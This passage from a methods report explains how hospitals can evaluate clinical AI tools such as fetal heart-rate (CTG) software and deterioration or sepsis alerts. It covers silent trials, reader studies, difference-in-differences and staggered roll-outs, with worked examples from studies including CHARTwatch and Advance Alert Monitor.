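A single ward can therefore find faults and count alerts in a few months, but it can't measure sensitivity well. The Health Research Authority's *Fit4Labour app* describes Oxford researchers' plan to run Fit4Labour on live traces from 100 patients. That is enough to test whether the wireless connection works, but if 1% of babies have acidaemia, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 patients' babies will have it.

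Running the silent trial for a full year lets the ward look for drift, a change in patients, equipment or record-keeping that alters the predictions. With 250 monitored births a month, alerts should occur in about 39 labours on average, and in 28 to 50 in most months. If the number jumps to 70 just after the hospital replaces its monitors, the new monitors are the likely cause.

The most useful measurement is lead time, the interval between the hidden alert and the staff's own response. Suppose that in one year 30 babies have acidaemia and the tool flags 24 of them. For 16 of these, a midwife had called a doctor before the alert. The tool could therefore have brought help sooner for at most eight babies, or 33% of those it flagged (95% confidence interval 18% to 53%). If staff called a doctor within five minutes of the alert for five of those eight, the tool could have made a real difference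 to only three.

*Is short-term-variation of fetal-heart-rate a better predictor of fetal acidaemia in labour?* describes a practical way to record the times of events accurately. Midwives could press a button on the monitor to mark events such as giving a drug. Clinicians saw the ordinary heart-rate pattern but not the additional measures the computer calculated.

Hiding the output doesn't remove the treatment paradox, but researchers can identify the labours in which staff intervened after a hidden alert and report those labours separately. They can't learn how staff would respond to alerts, because staff don't see them.

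### When the hidden tool flags a patient in danger

If the software in a silent trial gives a baby a very high risk score that staff can't see, and no one in the room seems worried, should a researcher who sees this call the midwife?

The closest established rule comes from imaging research. *Incidental findings in population imaging revisited* reports wide agreement that researchers have a duty to disclose clinically relevant findings they detect. It argues that researchers should also take responsibility for choices that affect how likely they are to detect such findings, such as who reviews the scans.

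An unproven alert is weaker evidence than a tumour on a scan. On the example ward, the tool would flag about 470 labours a year, and in about 446 of them the baby would not have acidaemia. If researchers reported every alert, the trial would no longer be silent and many women might have interventions they didn't need. The case for keeping alerts hidden, like the case for a control group, is that nobody yet knows whether acting on them helps.

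During a silent trial, the hospital can store the tool's output unread until after the birth, so that nobody knowingly withholds a warning. This is defensible while the tool's accuracy on live data is unknown, but it becomes harder to defend as evidence accumulates. Alternatively, a senior clinician outside the care team can review the few highest-risk traces as they occur and call the ward if the trace itself looks dangerous by ordinary standards. Researchers then have to analyse those labours separately, because the trial influenced the care given. Either way, the protocol should state the rule in advance and set a date for an interim review. If the review finds that the tool repeatedly gives early warning of cases that staff miss, the hospital should end the silent phase and test the alerts openly.

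A study still needs oversight when the tool's output is hidden. In the United States, silent studies typically qualify for expedited ethics review, but the review board must also decide whether the software counts as a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*.

### What reviews of silent trials have found

*STEP* (2026) reports that a 2026 review by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a statement from Adelaide University, where Tikhomirov works, describes huge variation in how researchers ran these trials and what they measured. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. There are no formal guidelines, though McCradden leads an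 international project to write some. A second review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, also concludes that methods vary and are not standardised.

The word "silent" has no fixed meaning. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors in Singapore made their decisions about patients awaiting surgery, then put their questions to a chatbot and read its answers. The researchers called this a silent deployment, but a clinician who reads a better answer just after deciding may well change the decision, or decide differently for the next patient. Readers of a silent trial report therefore need to know who could see the output, and when.

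### A randomised test with 211 clinicians

A reader study measures how a tool's output changes clinicians' judgements, which a silent trial can't do. The clinicians assess stored cases, some with the output and some without.

Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues (2026), in *Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour*, recruited 211 midwives, obstetricians and trainee doctors in 23 countries through a website. They used 100 recordings from the public Czech dataset, half of them from babies with a cord pH below 7.15. For each case, a clinician saw the last 45 minutes of the trace and a few facts such as gestational age, then predicted whether the pH would be below 7.15. The website immediately showed whether the prediction was correct.

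Two thirds of the cases, chosen at random for each clinician, came with the output of DeepCTG, a simple model that calculates the risk from four measurements of the baby's heart rate. The clinicians saw the estimated risk, its category (low, moderate or high), and how much each feature of the trace contributed. They made 8,219 assessments.

| | Without DeepCTG | With DeepCTG |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 54.0% | 61.4% |
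| Sensitivity | 49.3% | 61.7% |
| Specificity | 58.7% | 61.2% |

The improvements in correct predictions and sensitivity were statistically significant, but the change in specificity was not (p = 0.14). Midwives, obstetricians and trainees all improved, as did junior and senior staff. Clinicians' success rates also varied less, with the standard deviation falling from 12.0% to 8.2%. Ben M'Barek and colleagues cite an earlier study by Costa and colleagues, which used different software and 204 recordings and found a larger rise, from 46% to 70%.

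The cases shown with the output were chosen at random, so the output must have caused the improvement. The size of the improvement is less certain than the paper's confidence intervals suggest. They match what 8,219 independent assessments would give, but the clinicians all judged the same 100 recordings, and the tool might help more or less on others.

Clinicians also made limited use of the tool. They disagreed with the model in 41.0% of cases when they couldn't see its output and 31.6% when they could. (The article gives these figures the other way round, but only this order fits its overall figure of 34.6%.) When they disagreed, the model was right about two thirds of the time. These figures imply that DeepCTG alone was right in about 71% of cases, so clinicians would have been right more often if they had always followed it. This comparison may overstate the model's advantage, because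 its developers had already validated it on the same Czech dataset.

The study had no outside funding. Two of the researchers own shares in Genos Care, the company they work for, and the team was testing its own tool.

### Why this gives no effect on babies

Randomisation makes a comparison fair, but it doesn't change what the study compares. Ben M’Barek and colleagues estimated the effect of DeepCTG on answers to a question about babies born years earlier, and those answers could not change what happened to the babies.

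Clinicians might also answer differently on a ward. Half the recordings came from babies with a low pH, and after a few dozen cases with instant feedback, a clinician could work out that low values were common. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 babies have a pH below 7.15 and clinicians read the traces exactly as they did in the study. Without the tool, they would find 49 of the 100 and raise 372 false alarms. With it, they would find 62 and raise 349 false alarms. No ward could respond urgently to 411 alarms in 1,000 labours, so clinicians would become more reluctant to call a trace abnormal, and nobody knows how much the tool would help them once they did.

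Participants were also under no time pressure. They could log out and come back later, whereas a midwife may be watching a trace, comforting the mother and looking for a doctor at the same time. Participants knew they were seeing the end of labour, and they saw the baby's birth weight, which staff can only estimate before the birth. The researchers had also excluded caesareans.

The most important limitation is that participants predicted a pH but didn't say whether they would call a doctor or operate. The study therefore supports the claim that the output can change what clinicians think, but not that it changes what they do. The INFANT software had also done well on stored traces, but it made no difference to babies' outcomes in the trial.

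### Matching nurses' readings

In an agreement study, researchers compare an algorithm's reading of a trace with a human one. Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues (2026), in *Non‐inferiority analysis of a fetal heart rate artificial intelligence algorithm*, tested an algorithm that labels features of the CTG, such as decelerations (temporary drops in heart rate). They calculated that they needed 731 tracings and used 800, each 30 minutes long, from five US hospitals. Ten nurses labelled 80 tracings each, and the algorithm labelled all 800. Panels of three specially certified nurses then accepted or rejected each reading without knowing whether it came from a nurse or the algorithm.

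The algorithm passed the test for a feature if its acceptance rate from the panels was less than 15 percentage points below the nurses' rate, even at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval.

| Feature | Nurses' readings accepted | Algorithm's readings accepted | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline heart rate | 69.3% | 65.9% | 3.4 (−1.5 to 8.3) |
| Variability | 91.4% | 93.1% | −1.8 (−4.1 to 0.6) |
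| Accelerations | 92.9% | 89.9% | 3.0 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Decelerations | 80.6% | 73.5% | 7.1 (3.7 to 10.6) |
| Type of deceleration | 74.0% | 64.9% | 9.1 (5.4 to 12.9) |
| Contraction frequency | 43.0% | 34.8% | 8.3 (3.6 to 12.9) |
| Contraction duration | 44.0% | 21.9% | 22.1 (17.4 to 26.9) |

The algorithm passed the non-inferiority test on six of the seven features and failed on contraction duration. It still narrowly failed on duration when the researchers reanalysed the results with a 20-second tolerance. Non-inferior here means not worse than the nurses by as much as 15 points. On four of the six features it passed, the whole interval for the difference lies above zero, so the algorithm was worse than the nurses by more than chance would explain. It detected 74% of the tracings with decelerations, compared with 91% for the nurses. Pardasani and colleagues acknowledge that the 15-point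 margin may be too wide and that missing decelerations matters, since a deceleration can signal a need for prompt action.

Even perfect agreement with nurses wouldn't show that the algorithm predicts harm, because the study had no data on the babies' condition at birth. The developers trained the algorithm on nurses' labels, so the better it matches nurses, the more of their mistakes it reproduces. If a model predicts harm better than nurses do, its output must sometimes differ from their judgement, as DeepCTG's did from the clinicians' in the reader study. Agreement is a reasonable goal for software that fills in the routine description of a trace, which is closer to what this algorithm does.

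GE HealthCare employs five of the six researchers and supported the sixth researcher's employer for the study. The data are not available to outsiders, for legal and commercial reasons.

### Usability and first live use

Even an accurate tool can fail if staff misread it. The Fit4Labour study involved 26 midwives and doctors at three English hospitals. Twelve in Oxford helped improve successive versions, and 14 in Birmingham and Buckinghamshire tested the finished one. They entered details for four invented cases while researchers timed them and noted errors, then took part in group discussions or interviews.

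The average usability scores were high but came from only seven midwives. The four in Birmingham gave the tool 76.3 out of 100, and the three in Buckinghamshire gave it 94.2. Tome and colleagues recruited participants through department managers, who may have picked people comfortable with computers. Members of the development team also helped run the evaluation.

The discussions were more informative than the scores. Midwives thought a numerical risk would help them persuade a doctor to come. One said, "It helps put into words when you are not happy with a trace." But clinicians also noticed that the tool had no place for a previous stillbirth, bleeding before labour or reduced movements, and they worried that it could be falsely reassuring. That worry is reasonable, because when the algorithm used the first 20 minutes of the trace in more than 147,000 past births, it identified only about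 one in three of the babies who later had severe complications. The usability score doesn't reflect these missed cases, because the invented cases had no real outcomes to compare with the tool's colours.

The next step after usability testing and a silent trial is an early live study, in which a few clinicians use the tool on real patients and can act on what it shows. Vasey (2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a 27-item checklist for reporting such studies, which 151 experts from 18 countries helped to develop. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which says, for example, that researchers should describe the intended users, current standard practice and how the tool will fit into care. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* groups the checklist's concerns under clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Like TRIPOD+AI,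 DECIDE-AI covers only reporting.

In an early live study of 200 labours, the example model would flag about 31 women. If staff acted on 19 of those alerts, the confidence interval for the proportion acted on would be 44% to 76%, hardly narrower than the 40% to 80% range assumed in the decision-analytic model. A study of 1,000 labours would narrow the interval to about 8 percentage points either side of the estimate. Both studies would be far too small to measure an effect on acidaemia, but researchers watching 200 labours could see a midwife silence the alert, or stop looking at the trace because the screen is green.

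### What each result justifies next

| Study | A good result justifies | A reason to stop or redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement study | Testing the algorithm against babies' outcomes in past records | It misses features that nurses catch |
| Usability study | A silent trial, if accuracy on past records is adequate | Staff misread the output |
| Reader study | An early live study, once a silent trial has succeeded | Clinicians do no better with the output |
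| Silent trial | An early live study | Most alerts are wrong, late or about cases staff already know |
| Early live study | A comparison of patients' outcomes, randomised if possible | Staff ignore the alerts or act on them unsafely |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a similar order for tools that help choose heart drugs: tests on past records, external validation, a silent trial, an early live study, a randomised trial, and monitoring in routine use. The order needn't be rigid, and a ward can save time by running a reader study during its silent trial.

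If a randomised trial isn't possible, the hospital should keep the data from its silent trial. The stored alerts show which women triggered an alert while alerts were hidden from staff. After the hospital switches the tool on, it can compare these women with those whose alerts staff can see.

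## Comparing outcomes before and after, and between wards

Once staff can see a tool's alerts, a hospital can compare patients treated with and without the tool. The easiest comparison is with the hospital's own patients from before the launch. A better study also accounts for existing trends in outcomes, differences between the patient groups, and changes over the same period on wards without the tool.

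These choices can change the answer a great deal. In the invented example below, one ward switched on a deterioration alert at the start of year 4 and the other never had one.

| Year | Deaths on the ward with the tool | Deaths on the ward without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| 4 (tool switched on) | 1.6% | 1.6% |

### Before and after

In a before-after study, the evaluator subtracts the old rate from the new one. The death rate on the ward with the tool fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, so the apparent effect is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, or 24%. This is the tool's effect only if the rate would otherwise have stayed at 2.1%, which is unlikely because it had already been falling for two years.

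Hospitals also tend to buy safety tools after something has gone wrong. A labour ward with 3,000 monitored births a year and a steady 3 in 1,000 risk of serious harm should expect nine cases a year, but about one year in 25 it will have 15 or more by chance. If managers install software after such a year and the count then returns to nine, harm will seem to have fallen by 40%, an effect called regression to the mean.

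Many other things can change around the time of a launch, and most of them leave traces that an evaluator can look for.

| What may have changed | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Outcomes were already improving | Plot the monthly rate for at least two years before the launch |
| Staff record the outcome differently | Compare numbers of cases as well as percentages, and count missing results |
| The patients are different | Compare age, illness on arrival and the share who reach the alert threshold |
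| The ward has more staff, or more experienced ones | Compare rosters, and check outcomes that the tool couldn't affect |
| The hospital introduced something else | Get a dated list of new guidelines, training and equipment |

Changes in recording are easy to miss. Suppose a labour ward tests cord blood in 1,800 of 3,000 births before the software is launched and finds acidaemia in 36 babies, or 2.0% of those tested. The software makes midwives think about acidaemia more often, so in the next 3,000 births they test 2,700 and find 41 cases, or 1.5%. The percentage has fallen by a quarter, although the ward found more affected babies than before.

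### Interrupted time series

An evaluator with several years of monthly figures can estimate where the trend was heading and compare the new figures with that. A common version fits this equation:

rate = a + b × month + c × (1 after the launch, 0 before) + d × months since the launch

Here a is the starting level and b is the trend before the launch. The tool's apparent effect consists of c, the jump at the launch, and d, the change in slope afterwards. In the example, the death rate was falling by 0.2 percentage points a year, so the expected rate in year 4 was 1.9%. The observed 1.6% is 0.3 points lower, not 0.5.

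The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the launch. Three yearly figures are far too few to establish a trend, and even with monthly data the forecast becomes less reliable the further it runs past the launch.

The forecast matters a great deal in the evaluation of COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that predicts sepsis in emergency departments. The model alerts the nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch and 1,152 from the 145 days after it, at two emergency departments in San Diego.

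| | Before | Forecast without COMPOSER | Observed with COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who got the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

The reported effect is a death rate 1.9 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives saved in five months. Only 0.8 points of this was an actual fall. The other 1.1 points were a rise that the statistical model predicted but didn't happen. The prediction could be right, since the period after the launch ran from December to April and the model allowed for the season. But the model was based on only two earlier winters, both during the covid-19 pandemic. The improvement in recommended care is more convincing because it hardly depends on the prediction.

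The departments also recorded more sepsis patients, rising from about 7.2 a day before the launch to 7.9 after it, while sepsis deaths stayed at about 0.75 a day. The departments may have been busier, or the alerts may have led staff to test more people and find milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. Boussina and colleagues found no difference in how ill patients were when sepsis began, which is evidence against the second explanation but doesn't exclude it.

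Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Both used COMPOSER, so neither could serve as a comparison for the other. Boussina and colleagues say no other improvement programme was running at the time, but they acknowledge the lack of a comparison group.

A time series with comparison wards is stronger. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes one from South Korea that covered 42,476 admissions to 12 nursing units. Some units used a machine-learning tool that predicts falls, and matched units used a simple questionnaire. When the tool was introduced, the rate of falls immediately dropped more in the units that used it, and nurses there took more preventive measures. But the advantage didn't grow over time, and injuries from falls didn't decrease.

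### Adjusting for a different mix of patients

If patients after the launch are healthier than those before it, the death rate will fall even if the tool has no effect. For example, if 5% of frail patients and 1% of others die, with or without an alert, the overall death rate will fall when a smaller share of patients are frail.

| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Frail patients | 300 | 200 |
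| Other patients | 700 | 800 |
| Deaths | 22 (2.2%) | 18 (1.8%) |

The useless tool appears to prevent nearly a fifth of deaths. The evaluator can correct this with a propensity score, the probability that a patient with given characteristics belongs to the group with the tool. Here it is 200/500 = 0.40 for frail patients and 800/1,500 = 0.53 for the others. One method, overlap weighting, gives each patient from after the launch a weight of 1 minus the score and each patient from before it a weight equal to the score. The frail patients count as 200 × 0.60 = 120 after the launch and 300 × 0.40 = 120 before it. The others count as 373 in both periods, and the weighted death rate is 2.0% in both.

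Real studies estimate the score from dozens of characteristics, but the weights can balance only what staff recorded. They also don't adjust for changes in the hospital. If a ward hired ten more nurses in the month it switched on the tool, weighting the patients won't separate the tool's effect from that of the extra nurses.

Better record-keeping can even make the adjustment harmful. If staff start noting diabetes more thoroughly after the launch, patients admitted afterwards look sicker on paper than they are. The evaluator then expects too many deaths and credits the tool with preventing the excess. One warning sign is a sudden rise in recorded illnesses while laboratory results stay the same.

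### Comparing observed outcomes with predictions from earlier care

Instead of weighting the old patients, an evaluator can use them to build a model that predicts how each new patient would have done under the old care. Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, set out this method and the conditions it needs. The estimated effect is

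(1/N) × sum of (observed outcome − predicted risk)

over the N patients who got the new treatment. If a model built on earlier births predicts 100 cases of acidaemia in the first 10,000 births with a tool, and 85 occur, the estimate is 15 fewer cases per 10,000. With numbers this small, chance alone could explain the gap.

The model must predict risk from what staff knew before the tool could influence care, such as the mother's age and previous births. The tool's own prediction model is suitable only if it is well calibrated on the old births. A model that overestimates every risk by a quarter will predict 125 cases where 100 would occur, so a tool that has no effect will seem to prevent a fifth of the predicted cases.

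Meijerink and colleagues list five conditions that together are enough to make the estimate valid. The examples here are from a labour ward.

| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Transportability | Under the old care, women with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same risk in both periods | The ward changes its rules for drugs that strengthen contractions |
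| Ignorability | Among women with the same recorded characteristics, those who get the tool would have had the same risk without it as those who don't | A senior midwife sends the most worrying cases to the rooms with the software |
| Consistency | The tool and the old care each mean one well-defined thing | Some rooms run an older version that gives different alerts |
| Positivity | Every kind of woman in the new group could have appeared in the old records | The unit starts to accept twin births |
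| Correct specification | The model describes correctly how risk depends on the characteristics | It assumes that risk rises steadily with age, when it rises steeply after 40 |

Evaluators can't test most of these directly, but they can check the model on patients who still get the old care. In the paper's example, which uses synthetic data modelled on Dutch radiotherapy, 93 patients with head and neck cancer got a new, more precise form of radiation. Of these patients, 25% had difficulty swallowing, while the model predicted that 47% would have had it under the standard form. Among the 207 patients who still got the standard form, observed and predicted rates agreed, with a confidence interval of 5 points either way. This agreement is reassuring, but doctors had selected the 93 patients because they expected the new form to benefit them, so the model could still be wrong about that group.

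On the labour ward, the evaluator would check the model's predictions in the rooms without software. Suppose the model predicts 50 cases there and 45 occur. It now overpredicts by about a tenth, perhaps because care has improved everywhere. If the same applies in the rooms with software, the evaluator should expect 90 cases instead of 100, and the tool's estimated effect shrinks from 15 cases to five. This check isn't possible if a ward switches on the software in every room at once.

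The method is convenient for small hospitals because they can use a published model without access to the patient records behind it. But they then usually lack the information to calculate a full confidence interval.

### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences uses a ward without the tool to estimate how much outcomes would have changed anyway:

(after − before, with the tool) − (after − before, without it)

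In the example, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.6% on the ward with the tool and from 1.9% to 1.6% on the other, so the result is

(1.6 − 2.1) − (1.6 − 1.9) = −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 percentage points.

The time-series estimate was 0.3 points because it adjusted for the earlier trend but not for other improvements in year 4, when the ward without the tool also did better than its own trend.

The method relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that the two wards' death rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool. The wards can still have different death rates and different kinds of patients. Both rates fell by 0.2 points a year in years 1 to 3, which supports the assumption. If the ward with the tool had already been improving faster, the remaining 0.2 points might just be a continuation of that trend.

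Trends that were parallel before the launch may diverge afterwards, for example if a new consultant or an outbreak of infection affects only one ward. Solving this requires more wards, not more patients on the same two. Chance is also a bigger problem, because all four rates are uncertain. With 4,000 admissions per ward per year, the 0.2-point effect has a 95% confidence interval from a 1.0-point fall in mortality to a 0.6-point rise.

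A study published in 2025 compared 94 US nursing homes that used an AI feature in their electronic records with 124 that had the same records without it. Over 11 quarters, 16 of 18 quality measures improved significantly more in the homes with the feature. But according to Kosmidis and colleagues, only 11 of the 16 passed the study's check for parallel trends, so the comparison group may not show how the other five would have changed without the feature. Among the 11, serious falls decreased by 9% (95% confidence interval 1% to 17%). Homes that pay for an AI feature may also be investing in other improvements.

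The tool must not affect the comparison group, but in another study in the same review it almost certainly did. An algorithm moved patient messages that looked urgent to the front of the nurses' queue. The researchers compared the change in waiting time for these messages with the change for all the others, and estimated a median saving of 9 minutes in working hours and 21 minutes outside them. But if the same nurses read urgent messages sooner, they read the others later, and that delay adds to the apparent saving. In a hospital, alerts could similarly draw the rapid response team away from wards without the tool. Staff who learn from the tool and then work on those wards would bias the result the other way.

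### CHARTwatch in Toronto

CHARTwatch predicts which patients on the general medicine wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will die or need intensive care. As *From compute to care* explains, it runs every hour and sends high-risk alerts to the phones of doctors and the nurse in charge. It also shows each patient's risk group in the software that doctors use to organise their work, and nurses in charge get a list by email twice a day. After a high-risk alert, senior staff promptly assess the patient, and nurses check on the patient every one to two hours.

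Amol Verma, who led the project, and his colleagues published their evaluation in September 2024. They used overlap weights to compare 4,023 general medicine admissions from November 2020 to June 2022 with 9,626 from November 2016 to June 2020. Excluding patients in palliative care, the death rate was 1.6% with CHARTwatch and 2.1% before it, with an adjusted risk ratio of 0.74. The hospital, Unity Health Toronto, presented this as a 26% reduction in its press release, *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients*.

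The researchers also had 8,470 admissions to heart, kidney and lung wards, which didn't use CHARTwatch.

| Comparison | Risk ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General medicine, after against before | 0.74 | 0.55 to 1.00 |
| Wards without CHARTwatch, after against before | 0.89 | 0.63 to 1.28 |
| Difference-in-differences | 0.79 | 0.50 to 1.24 |

The difference-in-differences estimate also suggests a reduction in deaths, and the estimated 21% would still be excellent. But its interval runs from half as many deaths to 24% more, so it doesn't establish that CHARTwatch saved anyone. The press release mentions the wards without CHARTwatch but not this result. In the unadjusted figures, deaths on those wards fell from 2.1% to 1.9%. Subtracting that fall from the original 0.5-point reduction leaves 0.3 points, or about 12 fewer deaths among 4,023 patients instead of 20.

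Figures in the press release also suggest that the patients had changed. CHARTwatch classed 17% of the earlier patients (1,656 of 9,626) as high-risk at some point, but only 12% of the later ones (482 of 4,023). The high-risk alerts can't explain this drop, because they were sent only after a patient had been classed as high-risk. The hourly risk display and the emails might have prompted earlier care, but the later patients may also have been less ill to begin with. The weights would correct for that difference only as far as the records captured it.

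The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises medical research, calls the 0.5-point difference tiny and suggests that confounding could explain it. Preventing one death for every 200 admissions would be a major achievement, but a modest bias is enough to produce a difference that small. The SGEM also calculates that reclassifying seven patients would have made the headline result statistically insignificant. Nearly all of the period with CHARTwatch fell within the pandemic. The researchers excluded patients with covid-19 or influenza, but that doesn't remove the pandemic's effects on staffing or on who came to hospital.

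Four of the researchers helped invent CHARTwatch and may get shares in the start-up that has since acquired it. However, the team published the weaker controlled result as well as the stronger one, and warned readers not to conclude that CHARTwatch caused the fall in deaths.

### Staggered roll-out: Advance Alert Monitor

When a group of hospitals introduces a tool one site at a time, those still waiting provide a comparison for those that have started. An event that affects only one hospital distorts the result less than it would in a study of two wards, and improvements common to all the hospitals also appear at the sites still waiting. The design assumes that the order in which hospitals start is unrelated to how their outcomes would have changed without the tool. If managers start with the hospitals that are already improving fastest, the tool will look more effective than it is.

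Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer that owns hospitals, introduced its Advance Alert Monitor this way in northern California. The program calculates a score every hour and raises an alert when a ward patient's risk of dying or needing unplanned intensive care in the next 12 hours reaches 8%. The alerts go to nurses working remotely, not to ward staff. These nurses check the patient's record, then call a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the doctor.

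*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) reports the launch of an alert program at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. The study covers three and a half years, including one year before the first launch. All patients' scores were calculated afterwards in the same way, which identified those who would have triggered an alert had their hospital already been using the program. Follow-up began at the first real or would-be alert in both groups, so the comparison avoids immortal time bias.

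| | Program running | Program not yet running |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays with an alert or would-be alert | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Died within 30 days of it | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Went to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |

Deaths were 23% lower with the program in the raw data, and 16% lower after adjustment for the hospital, the trend over time and how ill the patients were (risk ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The raw death rate fell at all 19 hospitals, though the last hospitals to start the program had few patients afterwards. Escobar estimates that the program prevented 3.0 deaths per 1,000 eligible patients.

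The analysis counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. They are probably concentrated in the last month, when every hospital had the program, so this would make the program look more effective than it was. But there were only about 1,000 alerts a month. Even if the study had missed every death among the last 1,000 patients, the true death rate with the program would have been about 16.9%, still well below 20.4%.

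Patients who never triggered an alert provide another check. If care had improved throughout the hospitals, one would expect fewer deaths among them too, but their risk ratio for death was 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02). This is good evidence that the benefit was concentrated where the program acted, although a general improvement might also have helped the sickest patients most. Intensive care admissions, however, fell by 9% among patients with alerts and by 6% among those without, so much of that decline may have had another cause.

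It's also unclear how the program saved lives. Escobar found no clinically important differences in treatment or in how often staff measured vital signs, and concedes that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could explain the results. As in New Jersey, the study can't separate the effect of the software from the rest of the program, which included staff training and rapid response nurses on duty around the clock with no patients of their own.

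Of the non-randomised studies of ward and sepsis alerts described here, this one gives the strongest evidence of fewer deaths. Managers drew lots to decide the order in which the first three hospitals started using the alert, but chose the order of the other 16 for practical reasons, such as location. Drawing lots for all 19 would have made it a randomised stepped-wedge trial.

Staggered studies have a less obvious weakness if a tool's benefit grows over time. In this example, one hospital starts using the tool in year 2 and another in year 3. The tool cuts the death rate by 1 percentage point in its first year of use and 2 points in its second, and nothing else changes.

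| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early hospital | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Late hospital | 10% | 10% | 9% |

Between years 1 and 2, the early hospital improves by 1 point more than the late one, which correctly measures the tool's effect. Between years 2 and 3, both improve by 1 point, so an evaluator who uses the early hospital as the comparison for the late one will wrongly conclude that the tool had no effect at the late hospital. Comparing each hospital only with those that haven't started using the tool avoids this error.

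### Patients whose alerts got a quick response

If every hospital already uses a tool, evaluators may be tempted to compare patients whose alerts staff answered quickly with the rest. The best-known such study examined TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the researchers analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they got antibiotics. After the researchers adjusted for how ill patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

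This comparison is open to immortal time bias, since a patient has to live long enough for someone to confirm the alert. Staff may also respond slowly for reasons that affect survival, such as a busy shift. Suppose a quick response makes no difference, but 10% of flagged patients die on quiet shifts and 20% on busy ones. If quick responses are more common on quiet shifts, patients who receive them will still die less often than those who receive slow ones.

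| | Quick response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet shifts | 48 of 480 died | 12 of 120 died |
| Busy shifts | 24 of 120 died | 56 of 280 died |
| Total | 72 of 600 (12%) | 68 of 400 (17%) |

Quick responses seem to prevent 29% of deaths, but the patients who received them may have differed from the others in ways that also affected survival. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* put this objection to Roy Adams, one of the TREWS researchers, who replied that features of the environment had little influence on how clinicians responded. His reply is relevant to anything the researchers could measure, but it doesn't address patients with vague symptoms, who may be both harder to recognise and harder to treat.

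In the COMPOSER study, patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse answered an alert with "Will Notify MD Immediately". For one typical patient, the predicted time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours with this answer and 14.5 hours with "No Infection Suspected". But a patient who looks infected would get antibiotics sooner than one who doesn't, with or without the software.

An unbiased comparison of quick and slow responses to TREWS alerts would estimate the benefit of answering promptly. It still wouldn't show whether a hospital should install the tool, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. Without TREWS, clinicians might have recognised many of the same patients just as early.

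### Recent results and the lack of maternity studies

The 2024 review *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found 19% fewer deaths with alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Pooling reduces random error, but if many studies share a bias, such as from sepsis care improving over the years, the average will be biased too. Outcome studies are still uncommon. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts measured what happened to care or patients. One of the three was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care.

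Kosmidis and colleagues looked for studies up to June 2026 that estimated the effect of a machine-learning tool in nursing or midwifery with a defensible comparison. They found ten. Five of the six non-randomised studies had at least one statistically clear favourable result. Two of the four randomised studies also had favourable results, but they were small, with 142 patients and 40 nurses. The other two had more than 1,300 patients each and found no clear benefit. One of these tested a sepsis alert in four children's emergency departments, where 39.0% of patients got the intended early treatment when alerts were visible and 38.9% when they were not. The tools differed too much for a fair comparison of study designs, but one would expect this pattern if non-randomised studies tended to overstate the tools' benefits.

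None of the ten tools was for maternity care. The review includes a maternity study from Ethiopia, but its researchers used machine learning as a statistical method, to estimate the effect of seeing the same midwives throughout pregnancy and birth. Kosmidis and colleagues excluded before-after studies without a comparison group, so a maternity unit may have published one that the review left out. The INFANT trial therefore remains the best evidence on how CTG software affects outcomes for babies.

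### How many births a maternity unit would need

A before-after study compares two groups, so it needs about as many births as the trials in the earlier calculations. The next table gives the total number of births needed, divided equally between the periods or wards, again for a 20% reduction and 90% power.

| Outcome | Before-after | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, 3 per 1,000 births | 314,000 | 1.3 million |
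| Cord blood pH below 7.05, 19 per 1,000 births | 49,000 | 206,000 |

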